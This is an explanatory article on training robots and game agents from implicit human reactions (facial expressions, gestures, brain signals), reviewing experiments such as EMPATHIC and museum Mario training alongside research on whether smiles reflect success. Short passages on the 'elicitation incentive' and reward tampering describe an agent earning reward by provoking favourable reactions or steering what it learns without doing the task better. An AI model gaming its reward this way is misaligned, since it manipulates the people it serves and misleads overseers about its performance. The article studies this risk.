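# Facial expressions, gestures, brain signals and other unintended human reactions as reward for learning agents

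## What implicit human feedback is and how a reaction becomes a reward

Implicit human feedback is information about a machine's performance that people give through reactions they did not intend as instruction. For example, a person watching a robot arm sort rubbish might frown when it drops a plastic bottle into the bin for aluminium cans. The frown was not meant for the robot, but a program with a camera could detect from it that something had gone wrong, and the robot could use that to sort better next time. Researchers have tried to train robots and game-playing programs on frowns, smiles and nods, and on the brain activity that occurs when a person sees a mistake.

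The sorting robot comes from an experiment by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They scored the robot +2 for each can it recycled, −1 for any other object it put in the bin and 0 the rest of the time, and filmed people watching it.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a high numerical score. The agent is the program together with any robot it controls. At each moment the agent is in some state, which for the sorting robot means the positions of the arm and the objects on the table. It takes an action, such as closing the gripper, which leads to a new state. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state, or sets the probability of each action.

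The reward is the number that follows an action. In the sorting task, it is +2, −1 or 0. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the robot bins a can now and a bottle two steps later, the return is 2 + 0.9² × (−1) = 1.19. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out the standard form of the agent's aim, which is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

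Somebody has to supply the agent's reward. A programmer can write a rule that recognises cans, but for many tasks people can recognise good work without being able to define it in a rule. One solution is to use feedback from a person who watches the agent.

### What makes feedback implicit

Explicit feedback is evaluation that a person gives on purpose, such as a button press, a rating or a choice between two behaviours. Whether feedback is explicit or implicit depends on the person's intention, regardless of which sensor picks up the signal. A deliberate thumbs-up at the camera is explicit, even though software has to find the hand in the video and interpret the gesture.

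Other authors define implicit feedback differently. One existing classification, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe as rather broad in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, combines two criteria. Explicit feedback is conscious and ready for the learner to use, while implicit feedback needs processing first. The thumbs-up is conscious but needs processing, so it fits neither category. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, sort by medium, calling button presses explicit, social cues such as facial expressions implicit, and biological signals "intrinsic". Sorting by intention would put an unplanned frown and an unplanned brain response in the same category.

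Deliberate smiles are hard to classify as implicit feedback. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train a character in the video game Infinite Mario by pressing keys. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the character, with happy ones as reward and sad ones as punishment, although only the key presses did. Visitors who were told this tended to exaggerate their expressions, and a program could then predict their key presses from their faces more accurately.

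A smile of that kind is explicit feedback through a new channel. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) makes the same point about earlier experiments, some of which were "partially explicit" because they asked participants to teach through their reactions. Accuracy on performed smiles is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on unrequested ones, and probably overestimates it. Cui and colleagues told viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and tied their pay to the robot's score to give them a reason to care. A person who works out that the robot adapts to their face can still start frowning on purpose, a risk the team lists.

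### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues write the problem as a list of eight items, ⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩, where H stands for the human.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the sorting task |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states, including anything about the person or the room that affects reactions | Arm, objects, whether the viewer is distracted |
| A | The possible actions | Movements of the arm and gripper |
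| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action | How likely a grip on a can is to hold |
| d₀ | The probabilities of the starting states | How the objects lie at the outset |
| γ | The discount factor | How much less a can counts if it comes later |
| Rᴴ | The person's own reward function, hidden from the agent | How much this viewer wants cans in the bin and minds bottles there |
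| Xᴴ | The possible observations of the person's reactions | Video of the viewer's face |
| Ξ | The observation function: the probability of each observation, given what the agent has done and given Rᴴ | How likely this viewer is to frown after a bottle |

The agent has to maximise the return under Rᴴ without receiving Rᴴ as an input. It receives only a stream of observations x from Xᴴ, at times that need not line up with its own steps. This is a variant of the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for agents that cannot see the whole state of the world, in which the hidden part is what the person values.

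Interpreting the reactions then depends on Ξ. Suppose a viewer frowns each time a bottle goes into the bin. The viewer may object to the bottle going there, or may want it there and be frowning in concentration. No number of frowns can distinguish the two without an outside assumption about how values produce reactions. Cui's team based its assumption on the payment scheme, which gave viewers a stake in a reward function the researchers already knew. The team then used the known rewards as labels to train a reaction mapping, a function that converts recorded reactions into a quantity the agent can use.

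The assumption can fail. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) label each robot action by how close it is to what a near-optimal policy would have done, and they concede that the participant may have judged it differently. Reactions can also change while values stay the same. In Cui's model, Rᴴ stays constant while the viewer's expectations change, so a viewer who has come to expect bottles in the bin may stop frowning at them but still mind them as much as before.

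Designers must also decide what a reaction measures. A frown might reflect the reward of the last event, whether the action was the best one available, or how the action compares with the agent's usual behaviour (the action's "advantage"). Poole and Lee describe COACH, a training method that treats feedback as a measure of advantage, on the grounds that people praise good behaviour less once it has become routine.

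### Three uses of a decoded reaction

A decoder is the trained program that reads the raw signal. In this example, it outputs p, the probability that the viewer saw an error, which is 0.8 after a bottle lands in the bin and 0.1 after a can does. The bin also has a cheap sensor that adds +1 to the task's reward for any object.

**The reaction as the whole reward.** A simple conversion is h = 0.5 − p, which gives −0.3 for the bottle and +0.4 for the can. An agent trained on h alone learns to bin cans and leave bottles, and the sensor plays no part. Other systems use different conversions. Much of the work on brain signals uses the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in the brain's electrical activity after a person perceives an error. Poole and Lee describe systems that turn a detected ErrP into −1 and its absence into either +1 or nothing. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement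 Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses 1 − p alongside rewards from the task. That would give the bottle 0.2 and the can 0.9, which keeps the same order, but even the worst reaction would no longer lower the return. Each extra step also earns 0.5 more than under 0.5 − p, which favours taking longer if a run ends when the job is done.

This method adds the reaction h to the task's own reward r, so the agent receives r + αh, where α is the feedback weight. With α at 0.3, the bottle earns 1 + 0.3 × (−0.3) = 0.91 and the can earns 1.12. Cans now earn more than bottles, but bottles still earn a positive reward, so a robot that has run out of cans will start on the bottles. Only a weight above about 3.3 would make the bottle's reward negative, and that weight would also multiply the decoder's mistakes by more than three.

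Adding a human signal to the task reward therefore works better when that reward is correct but rare than when it is wrong. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested this addition on a simulated arm that otherwise received rewards only for success and penalties for collisions. The arm did best when the human signal had a weight of 0.3, but at 0.5 it succeeded less often than with no human signal. The signal can also be added elsewhere in the algorithm. Santaniello's team found that it had little effect when added to the reward and more when added to the agent's running estimate of the return from each action.

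**The reaction as evidence.** The agent can instead keep several candidate reward functions and infer which one the person holds. Cui and colleagues use Bayes' rule in the form P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m), where m is a candidate, q the event and x the reaction. Suppose the candidates are "cans only" (+2 for a can, −1 for anything else) and "clear the table" (+2 for any object), each with probability 0.5. The agent puts the bottle in the bin and the viewer frowns. From the frown, the decoder gives a probability of 0.8 that this was an error, as "cans only" implies, and 0.2 that it was a success, as "clear the table" implies. The probability of "cans only" rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected reward for binning another bottle falls from +0.5 to −0.4.

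A second frown with the same reading raises the probability to 0.94. This calculation treats the two frowns as independent, so if a headache caused both, they would still count as two separate pieces of evidence. A pleased face after a can doesn't change the probability, because cans are good under both candidates.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reasoning to behaviour such as pushing a robot away or switching it off. They treat the act as a choice from a set of options and assume that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that c stands for and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Someone who switches the robot off could have done nothing, so the robot should infer that standing still has a higher reward than what it was about to do. A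 frown fits this model less well because people do not choose to frown in order to get a better outcome. Its probability therefore has to be estimated from recordings of people frowning, not derived from an assumption of rational choice.

How reactions are used affects the elicitation incentive, the agent's gain from causing favourable reactions by means other than doing the task well. When reactions are the whole reward, a pleased face gives +0.4 whether a can or a joke caused it. In the evidence example, the face itself gave no reward, but using reactions as evidence protects against the incentive only under certain conditions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it can gain by steering what it learns. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*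 (2019) gives assumptions under which an agent gains from a person's data only when the data become more informative.

### Why use reactions at all

The usual argument for implicit feedback is that it saves effort. According to Cui, people react anyway, so the feedback takes no extra effort from them. Pressing buttons does take effort, and Li and colleagues point to earlier studies in which trainers gave plenty of feedback at the start and very little later on. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, add that continuous explicit feedback is sometimes impractical, as in autonomous driving or the rehabilitation of disabled people. (EEG, electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.) Poole and Lee see another use for brain signals, which could mark a person's own mistakes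 while they demonstrate a task.

A second argument for implicit feedback is that some people cannot press a button or speak. Santaniello and colleagues note that cameras recording faces and gestures do not help someone who cannot move, so they use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure slow changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. The needs of people with paralysis or in locked-in states have also long driven research on brain-computer interfaces.

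*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on effort from the comments of people who used two feeding robots. One robot times each bite by the user's head movements and chewing, and the other adjusts its approach in response to facial cues. All eleven comments about workload described it as lower. However, one user had to stay alert because the robot sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing. Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments, so the study gives little direct support to the argument about access.

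Brain signals also require some effort from the person, so "no cost" is too strong a description. The person wears a cap or headband and may have to sit through calibration, which fits the decoder to their own data. Poole and Lee add that the person must always give the agent some attention, and they consider it unsettled whether brain signals supply feedback faster or more steadily than buttons.

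### Kinds of evidence

Decoding studies record people's reactions to events whose quality the researchers already know, then test how well a decoder can infer that quality from the reactions. These studies can establish that the signal carries information. Accuracy alone can mislead, because if a robot errs one time in ten, a program that never reports an error is right 90% of the time. Sensitivity (the share of real errors the decoder flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct actions it flags as errors) are more useful, but neither measures whether an agent could learn from the decoder's output.

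The strongest test of this is a live experiment, in which a person's reactions change the agent while they watch it learn. Their reactions can then shift as the agent improves or becomes boring to watch. These experiments take a lot of work and tend to be small; Cui's had ten viewers.

Many researchers replay old recordings instead. The two 2025 studies by Kim and colleagues both used EEG from twelve people who had watched other robots and never saw the simulated arm that learned from their signals. Researchers can use replay to show that a decoder of a given quality is good enough to learn from, but not to find out how people would respond to what the agent does next. Cui's team expect learning to run differently with live viewers.

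Simulated feedback uses reactions computed from a formula. Researchers can vary the delay or noise, but the result is only as good as the formula. Poole and Lee warn that real feedback tends to be positive and changes with the agent's behaviour, and that a score based on distance from the goal may not capture either pattern.

In user studies, people report on effort, comfort and control, but a robot can do well on all three and still learn the wrong task. Theoretical arguments cover behaviour that no experiment has yet produced. A proof about an ideal reward-maximiser shows which behaviour would earn high reward under its assumptions, but not whether a real system with a noisy decoder and a short training run would ever find that behaviour.

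## Observational studies of whether faces show success

A robot can learn from a viewer's face only if the face changes with how well the robot is doing. The usual reason to expect this is that success makes people happy and happy people smile. Psychologists have tested whether happy people smile by watching people whose success was easy to see, including bowlers, sports fans and Olympic medallists.

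According to the psychologist Paul Ekman's basic emotion theory, a few emotions each produce their own facial expression, so a happy person should smile even when alone. According to the psychologist Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology theory, people use expressions to influence one another. A smile can then be a greeting or a reassurance, and how often a happy person smiles depends on who else is there. Much of the dispute between the two theories concerns the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth. Basic emotion theorists treat it as the sign of real happiness.

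### Bowlers, fans and medallists

Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, observed bowlers over 1,793 balls. They often smiled while looking at and talking to others, but not necessarily after knocking down all the pins. In a second study, of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled when facing their friends. Bowlers learn the score while facing the pins, so a smile caused by the score alone should have appeared then. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut compares the human smile to the bared-teeth display that other primates use to signal appeasement and affiliation.

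Later researchers repeated the comparison with other people. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, collect the results:

| People observed | Smiling while interacting with others | Smiling while not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers (1979) | 42% | 4% |
| Ice hockey fans (1979) | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians (1979) | 62% | 12% |
| Olympic gold medallists (1995) | Up to 76% of the time | 10% and 3% of the time |
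| Bowlers after a strike (2003) | 78% | 9% |
| Football fans after a goal (2003) | 70% | 7% |

Social contact strongly affected how much people smiled in every group, but events sometimes mattered too. The hockey fans Kraut and Johnston studied, 3,726 faces in all, smiled after events that favoured their team as well as when they were talking to each other. Pedestrians smiled slightly more in good weather. Kraut and Johnston called the link between smiling and emotional experience "erratic", which is a weaker claim than saying there is no link.

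The medallists provide the clearest comparison because their success stayed the same throughout. Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda observed gold medallists during the awards ceremony. The athletes smiled a lot while receiving their medals and greeting the crowd, but only 10% of the time while waiting behind the podium and 3% during the national anthem. Some later rated how happy they had been at each stage, and their ratings were similar across the stages. They may have smiled less during the anthem because people are expected to look solemn then. Ekman's theory includes such "display rules", the social norms that lead people to hide or exaggerate what they feel. A robot with a camera would have the same problem whether or not display rules were the cause, since it would see a serious face on a very happy person.

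### The dispute over judo winners

The main evidence that faces do show success comes from the 2004 Athens Olympics. Critics had long asked whether the expressions that emotion researchers recorded in laboratories also occur in real life, so Matsumoto and Willingham studied photographs of judo fighters at the moment a match ended. Of 40 fighters who had just won a gold or bronze medal match, 29 showed a Duchenne smile. The researchers argued that these first expressions came too early for the audience to have affected them, and they later repeated the result with blind fighters.

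Crivelli and colleagues replied that the pictures were an unsystematic sample by a sports photographer, and that nobody had separated fighters who were interacting with the crowd from those who were not. In their own test, trained coders went frame by frame through video of the first seven seconds after 55 wins at a Spanish youth championship and the first five seconds after 119 instant wins at international events. They counted fighters as interacting only if they faced the audience and made a communicative gesture, such as a greeting or a sign of triumph.

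Only 54 of the 174 winners smiled, and 33 of those smiles were Duchenne smiles. The fighter was interacting with the audience in 31 of those 33 cases. In the international sample, interaction multiplied the odds of a Duchenne smile by about six. Winning a medal multiplied them by 2.6, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

The paper's conclusion that happiness does not predict smiling is stronger than these numbers support. An effect that narrowly misses significance may still be real. The researchers asked only 20 of the fighters how they felt, and those with Duchenne smiles rated their happiness at 6.3 out of 7 on average, against 5.3 for the rest. That difference was not significant either, but a sample of 20 could easily miss a real one. The study also included no losers, so it cannot show how well a smile separates winning from losing.

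Across both samples in the study by Crivelli's team, Duchenne smiles were more common after larger successes, appearing in 24 of 78 medal winners but only 9 of 96 winners of preliminary rounds. The team attribute this difference to the larger and more enthusiastic crowds at medal matches. Even if they are right, a program could have used the smiles to guess which wins were important, though this would stop working if important matches were held without spectators.

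In the videos, the first facial movement came on average 2.4 seconds after the match in Spain and 1.8 seconds in the international sample, and Duchenne smiles took about 2.5 seconds in both. All but one of the 174 faces moved in some way. The most common movements were an open mouth and a lowered head, which may have come from exhaustion and from the habit of straightening the uniform before the referee's decision. A decoder watching these winners would therefore have had plenty of movement to interpret, most of it with no clear connection to winning.

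### Smiling at a machine that fails

Unlike athletes, who react to their own performance, a person watching a robot reacts to a machine. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, filmed 27 graduate students, each alone in a room with a computer that did not work properly. The students had to fill in a web form, supposedly to judge how easy it was to use. The form rejected their first attempt because of the date format and their second because a personal description was shorter than 500 characters. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, beside a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The students then had to solve distorted-text puzzles that were nearly impossible. Finally, the computer asked them to look into the camera and explain why they had been so slow.

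Close to 90% of participants smiled when they were naturally frustrated. In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company acted out frustration while describing a frustrating memory to an on-screen character that encouraged them to show it. Close to 90% of them did not smile. The best program for classifying clips as frustration, delight or neutral from face and voice was right 88% of the time on acted clips and 48% on natural ones. The two groups differed in occupation as well as task, so acting may not account for the whole gap.

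The students may have smiled at the broken form to be polite towards the colleagues running the study, or to cope. Hoque and colleagues also suggest that they were communicating with an imagined listener. They cite an experiment by Fridlund (1991) in which people who watched a pleasant film with friends smiled as much as people who only believed that their friends were watching it in another room. They also cite a study of preschool children, who showed more Duchenne smiles after failing a task than after succeeding. In pilot tests, many people felt awkward looking into the camera for the first time and laughed with embarrassment, so the researchers added a warm-up question and discarded the answers. A robot that starts learning as soon as its viewer sits down would treat that laughter as feedback.

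These results are a serious problem for any program that simply counts smiles. Suppose a machine succeeds half the time, everybody smiles when it succeeds, and 90% of people smile when it fails. A smile then raises the probability of success from 50% to only 53%.

How a smile changes over time may be more informative than whether it appears. Hoque's team compared 20 frustrated smiles from people filling in the form with 14 delighted smiles from people watching a video of a laughing baby. The frustrated smiles lasted 7.5 seconds on average and the delighted ones 13.8 seconds. A program that tracked the strength of each smile over time told the two kinds apart with 92% accuracy. Ten human judges who saw the clips without sound were right 69% of the time, and labelled only 54% of the frustrated smiles correctly. However, because the two kinds of smile came from different activities, the program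 may have learned partly to distinguish working from watching, and 34 clips are too few to be conclusive.

The experiment is closer than the sports studies to watching a robot fail, but the students were doing the task themselves, and a message had told them that they were slower than other people. Someone watching a robot arm drop a bottle has less reason to feel embarrassed or to apologise with a smile. They may find the accident funny, though, and would then also smile at a failure.

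### How strong the link is on average

An observer can infer an emotion from an expression only if people often show the expression when they feel the emotion and seldom show it when they do not. Most of the judo winners did not meet the first condition, and the frustrated students did not meet the second. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that facial movements reveal how a person feels, and found them to be unreliable signals of emotion. It also discusses companies that film job applicants during interviews. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), emotion-detection software may detect that a face has moved but not what the movement means psychologically.

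In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined earlier studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise to measure how strongly these emotions are linked to their predicted expressions. The average effect size for an emotion and its predicted expression occurring together was 0.13 when the whole expression had to appear, and 0.23 when part of it was enough. The correlation between the intensities of the reported emotion and the expression was 0.30. The researchers concluded that these emotions do not reliably occur together with their predicted expressions.

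Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They calculate that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses found in personality and social psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies of amusement, and studies that compared the same person at different moments, from their main analysis of happiness. Witkower and colleagues expect the association to be stronger with those studies included.

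A correlation of 0.30 can be large for social psychology but still weak evidence about a single event. If the intensities of emotion and expression follow a joint normal distribution, a person whose expression is stronger than average also has a stronger emotion than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A reward based on one such reaction would often have the wrong sign.

The objection about the excluded studies matters more for robots than the argument over what counts as a large effect. A robot with one viewer needs that viewer's face to differ between good and bad events, whether or not expressive people are happier than inexpressive people. Studies that compare different people mix these two questions, so they can find a weak link even when each person's own face is fairly consistent. Hoque's recordings suggest that people vary in how much their faces differ between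 good and bad events. Some students smiled much more strongly when delighted than when frustrated, while one smiled in much the same way in both conditions.

Some research with computers has found closer agreement. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* describes work with a computer tutor in which face-reading software matched the learners' own reports 75.6% of the time, after the researchers grouped similar emotions. Agreement was 84% for happiness but only 7% for surprise. The overall figure is hard to interpret, because a raw agreement rate can be high just because one emotion is common. The low figure for surprise fits the meta-analysis, in which surprise had the weakest link to its expression. This is a problem for robotics because a robot's mistake is often unexpected, so surprise may be the viewer's first response.

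In the more recent *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) take a position between the two camps. They accept that people smile more often when happy than when not, but describe the relationship as weak and variable. They attribute this partly to anatomy, because one system of nerves moves the face involuntarily in response to emotion and another moves it under voluntary control. Some patients with neurological damage can smile on request but not at a pleasant event, while others have the reverse problem. In most people the two systems work together, so an expression that comes purely from emotion is rare. They also report that four collections of mostly posed photographs supplied the faces for two-thirds of the face-perception studies published between 2000 and 2020. Hoque's results suggest that findings from such faces may not carry over to spontaneous ones.

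Smiling is also too narrow a measure for many kinds of approval. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall events that had evoked 22 different positive emotions and to describe them alone in front of a camera. Smiling was a distinctive feature of only eight of the emotions. Interest was associated with turning the head and determination with raising the chin, while five emotions, including admiration, had no distinctive facial movement. The analysis adjusted for how common each movement was overall, so people may still have smiled during the other 14 emotions, but no more than usual. The participants were also recalling events rather than living through them, and they chose the clips themselves. Even so, a smile detector may miss the reaction of a viewer who finds a robot's work interesting or admirable.

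### What a designer can infer from a smile

These studies mostly measure how feelings show on the face, but a reward based on faces also depends on how events affect feelings. A viewer may not care whether a robot gets a can into the recycling bin. If the event affects the face only through the feeling, and both relationships are linear, the two correlations multiply. For example, if the robot's success has a correlation of 0.6 with the viewer's happiness, and happiness has a correlation of 0.3 with smiling, then success has a correlation of only 0.18 with smiling.

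A facial expression meant for another person can still carry information about a robot's mistake. Two friends watching a robot may grimace at each other when it drops something, to make sure the other saw it. Behavioural ecology theory is therefore compatible with using faces as feedback, but it implies that their meaning depends on who is present and what the people are doing together.

For this reason, it is safer to learn a reaction mapping from events of known quality, as Cui's team did with people watching a driving game, than to decide in advance that smiles are good and frowns are bad. A learned mapping can use any movement that accompanies success, including an open mouth or a raised chin, and needs no theory of emotion. However, it is valid only in similar social situations. A mapping fitted to people watching alone may be wrong for the same people when they watch with friends.

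The robot itself can change the social situation. Fridlund's review of audience effects singles out eye contact as an influence on the faces people make, and a robot that turns towards its viewer or talks to them may become something like a companion. Suppose a robot earns one point for each smile, and its viewers smile as often as the bowlers in the 1979 study. It would average 0.04 points per observation from a viewer who attends only to the task and 0.42 from one who treats it as company, a tenfold increase with no improvement in its work. Designers can reduce this error by recording where the viewer is looking and whether anyone is speaking, and comparing reactions to good and bad events only within the same conditions.

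## Decoding experiments on faces and gestures

Cui and colleagues trained the reaction mapping in their method, EMPATHIC, on recordings of people watching a driving game called Robotaxi. They then tested the mapping on further recordings, on live viewers and on the can-sorting robot.

### The taxi game

In Robotaxi, a yellow bus drives around an eight-by-eight grid. It earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, and loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. All other moves earn nothing. The 17 viewers, mostly computer science students, each watched three sessions. They started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each session. The researchers then added or took away a dollar in chips for each point the bus won or lost, and at the end the viewers exchanged their chips for a gift card.

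The viewers drove the bus themselves in a practice round, so they knew what each object was worth. They also chose their vehicle from several that differed only in appearance, which the researchers thought would make them more attached to it. The bus headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random, with a new target after each hit and occasionally a change of target on the way. The researchers hoped people would react more to a bus that seemed to follow a plan and then abandoned it.

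Two of the researchers then watched the videos without seeing the game and marked every smile, pout, raised eyebrow, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, most often about a second and a half after the event. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were not strongly linked to either kind of event, which fits the studies of bowlers and frustrated students. Gestures looked much the same after a roadblock as after a parked car, although the penalty for one was five times the penalty for the other.

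### From video to probabilities

The team used OpenFace, a program that measures faces, to turn the video into readings for their network. For each frame, at 30 frames per second, OpenFace estimates which facial action units are active and how strongly. An action unit is a basic movement of the face, such as lowering the brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. OpenFace also estimates the position and angle of the head. The researchers subtracted a running average from the head readings so that where a person sat made no difference, and used a Fourier transform to measure how fast the head was moving back and forth. Nods and shakes are regular movements, so they stand out in this measurement. Finally, the team merged neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each reading.

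For each event, the network receives the merged frame in which the event happened and the 12 that follow. An automated search chose this window. The search also allowed frames from before the event, because people sometimes react in anticipation, but the best setting used none. The program therefore cannot judge an event until the window has passed, so the agent always receives its feedback late.

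The network outputs a probability for each of the three rewards. Training adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −log p(true reward) − λ₁ log p(true sign) + λ₂ ‖a − o‖

The first term is large when the network gives the true reward a low probability. The second is large when the network gives the true sign of the reward a low probability, so it treats −1 and −5 as one class. Its weight, λ₁, was set to 2 by the search. In the third term, which has a weight λ₂ of 1, a stands for the gestures the researchers marked by hand and o for the network's prediction of them. This term trains the network to recognise frowns and nods as a step towards recognising rewards.

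Suppose the bus hits a parked car and the network gives −5 a probability of only 0.2. If it gives −1 a probability of 0.7 and +6 a probability of 0.1, the first two terms add up to 1.61 + 0.21 = 1.82. If the probabilities of −1 and +6 are swapped, the terms add up to 1.61 + 2.41 = 4.02. The sum is therefore much smaller when the network confuses two penalties than when it confuses a penalty with a success.

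The network takes only the face as input, not the game, so the same mapping can be used for other tasks. However, the team trained it only on moments when the bus hit something. They also tried to predict subtler quantities at every step, including whether the bus had made the best available move and how surprising the move was. None of these attempts did better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect this is because the video barely changes from one step to the next while the correct answer does. The mapping can therefore be used to evaluate an event the agent has already detected, but not to find the moment when something went wrong. A robot whose task doesn't clearly mark such events would need another way to find them.

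### How well the mapping ranked outcomes

The main test was to work out from a viewer's face which object earned which reward. The researchers scored the answers with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking has a tau of 1, a reversed one has −1, and random guesses average 0. Three objects make three pairs, so someone who puts passengers first but swaps roadblocks and parked cars gets two pairs right and one wrong, for a tau of 0.33.

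Before training anything, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched part of one session from each of the 17 viewers, with coloured masks hiding what the objects were. Their mean tau was 0.209, meaning they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the six reached 0.569, or 40 of 51 pairs, and another did worse than chance. Because one of the six might do well by luck, the team divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by six. Only the best researcher passed, so the faces contained usable information, but the other five could not read it reliably.

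The trained network then ranked the objects from one held-out session per viewer. It beat random guessing with a p-value of 0.0024, or 0.0207 when trained without the hand-marked gestures, but these p-values do not show how large its advantage was. The network had trained on other sessions from the same 17 people, so the result shows that it could interpret new reactions from those people, which is easier than interpreting a stranger's.

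The network generally did well with the viewers whom the six researchers had read easily and badly with those they had found hard to read. A better network might not help much with the second group if their faces showed little.

The team also tested whether reactions could correct a mistaken starting belief. They used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the six possible rankings, as the agent later did with live viewers. The hardest error to correct was an initial 90% confidence in the ranking that swapped the two penalties, which fits the finding that people reacted similarly to both kinds of collision. Confusing the two penalties hardly matters for a taxi, which should avoid both collisions, but it would matter for a robot that sometimes has to choose between a small accident and a serious one.

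### Live viewers and a different task

In the live test, the bus updated the probability of each ranking from a viewer's reactions during a single session and drove according to the ranking that was most probable at the time. None of the ten viewers had contributed training data. The bus finished nine of the ten sessions with a positive score, which is better than a bus moving at random would average. The three rewards add up to zero, so a bus that hits all objects equally often earns nothing on average. Seven sessions ended with the highest probability on a ranking that put passengers first, which is enough for the bus to drive well. In three of the ten sessions, the final probability that passengers ranked first was close to 1.

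Two of the six rankings put passengers first, so an agent that ended each session on a random ranking would get seven or more out of ten right about 2% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. But seven successes in ten sessions are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%, which gives only a rough idea of how reliable the method is. A stricter comparison would have run the same agent on reactions recorded in a different session, to check that it was learning from this viewer's response to this bus.

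Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers tested their friends at home, without paying them or giving them a practice drive. They suspect that this made the results worse because the viewers had less reason to care and understood the task less well. Friends may also have been more willing to react than strangers would be.

For the can-sorting robot, the team retrained the network to distinguish only good from bad. The arm moved too slowly for the taxi game's time window, so they averaged the network's score over each whole run. Fourteen of the original viewers each watched seven of eight prepared runs. The researchers then averaged the scores across viewers and ranked the eight runs. This ranking correlated with the robot's actual earnings (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). Many pairs of runs were tied, because a run could earn only −1, 0 or +2. Without ties, a tau of 0.70 would mean that 85%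 of pairs were in the right order.

This is encouraging because the network was trained on reactions to a cartoon bus and then applied to reactions to a real robot arm. But the statistical evidence is weak. The sample size is eight runs, regardless of how many people watched them, and by a rough calculation, one more pair in the wrong order would have raised the p-value above 0.05. The ranking also pooled the reactions of 14 people, whereas a household robot may have only one person to observe.

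### Museum visitors and Mario

Li and colleagues used far more faces, and different labels, in their study of museum visitors training a Mario character. Each visitor pressed one key to approve of what Mario had just done and another to disapprove, and the program tried to predict from the visitor's face which key they had pressed. It was therefore trained to predict what the visitor wanted to tell the agent, whereas Cui's network was trained to predict how well the agent had done.

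The agent used TAMER, a method that learns to predict how much approval each action will receive in each situation and picks the action with the highest prediction. Visitors came in groups of up to four, usually relatives or friends, and trained their own agents in the same room for up to 15 minutes. Of the 561 participants, 498 provided usable data. The researchers excluded the rest for reasons such as missing parental consent or pressing the two keys alternately at random.

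The experiment had four conditions. In two of them, the researchers falsely told visitors that their faces would also train Mario. Two had an on-screen leaderboard showing how each member of the group was doing. The table gives the share of key presses that the program predicted correctly from two-second clips centered on the press.

| Condition | Visitors | Correct predictions | Random guessing |
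|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% | 50% |
| Told that faces would count | 100 | 70% | 51% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% | 50% |
| Both | 154 | 78% | 51% |

The data contained about 107,000 approving and 100,000 disapproving presses, so a program could not score well by always giving the more common answer. The researchers tested the program only on people who were not in its training data. This makes the study stronger evidence than EMPATHIC that a decoder can work on strangers.

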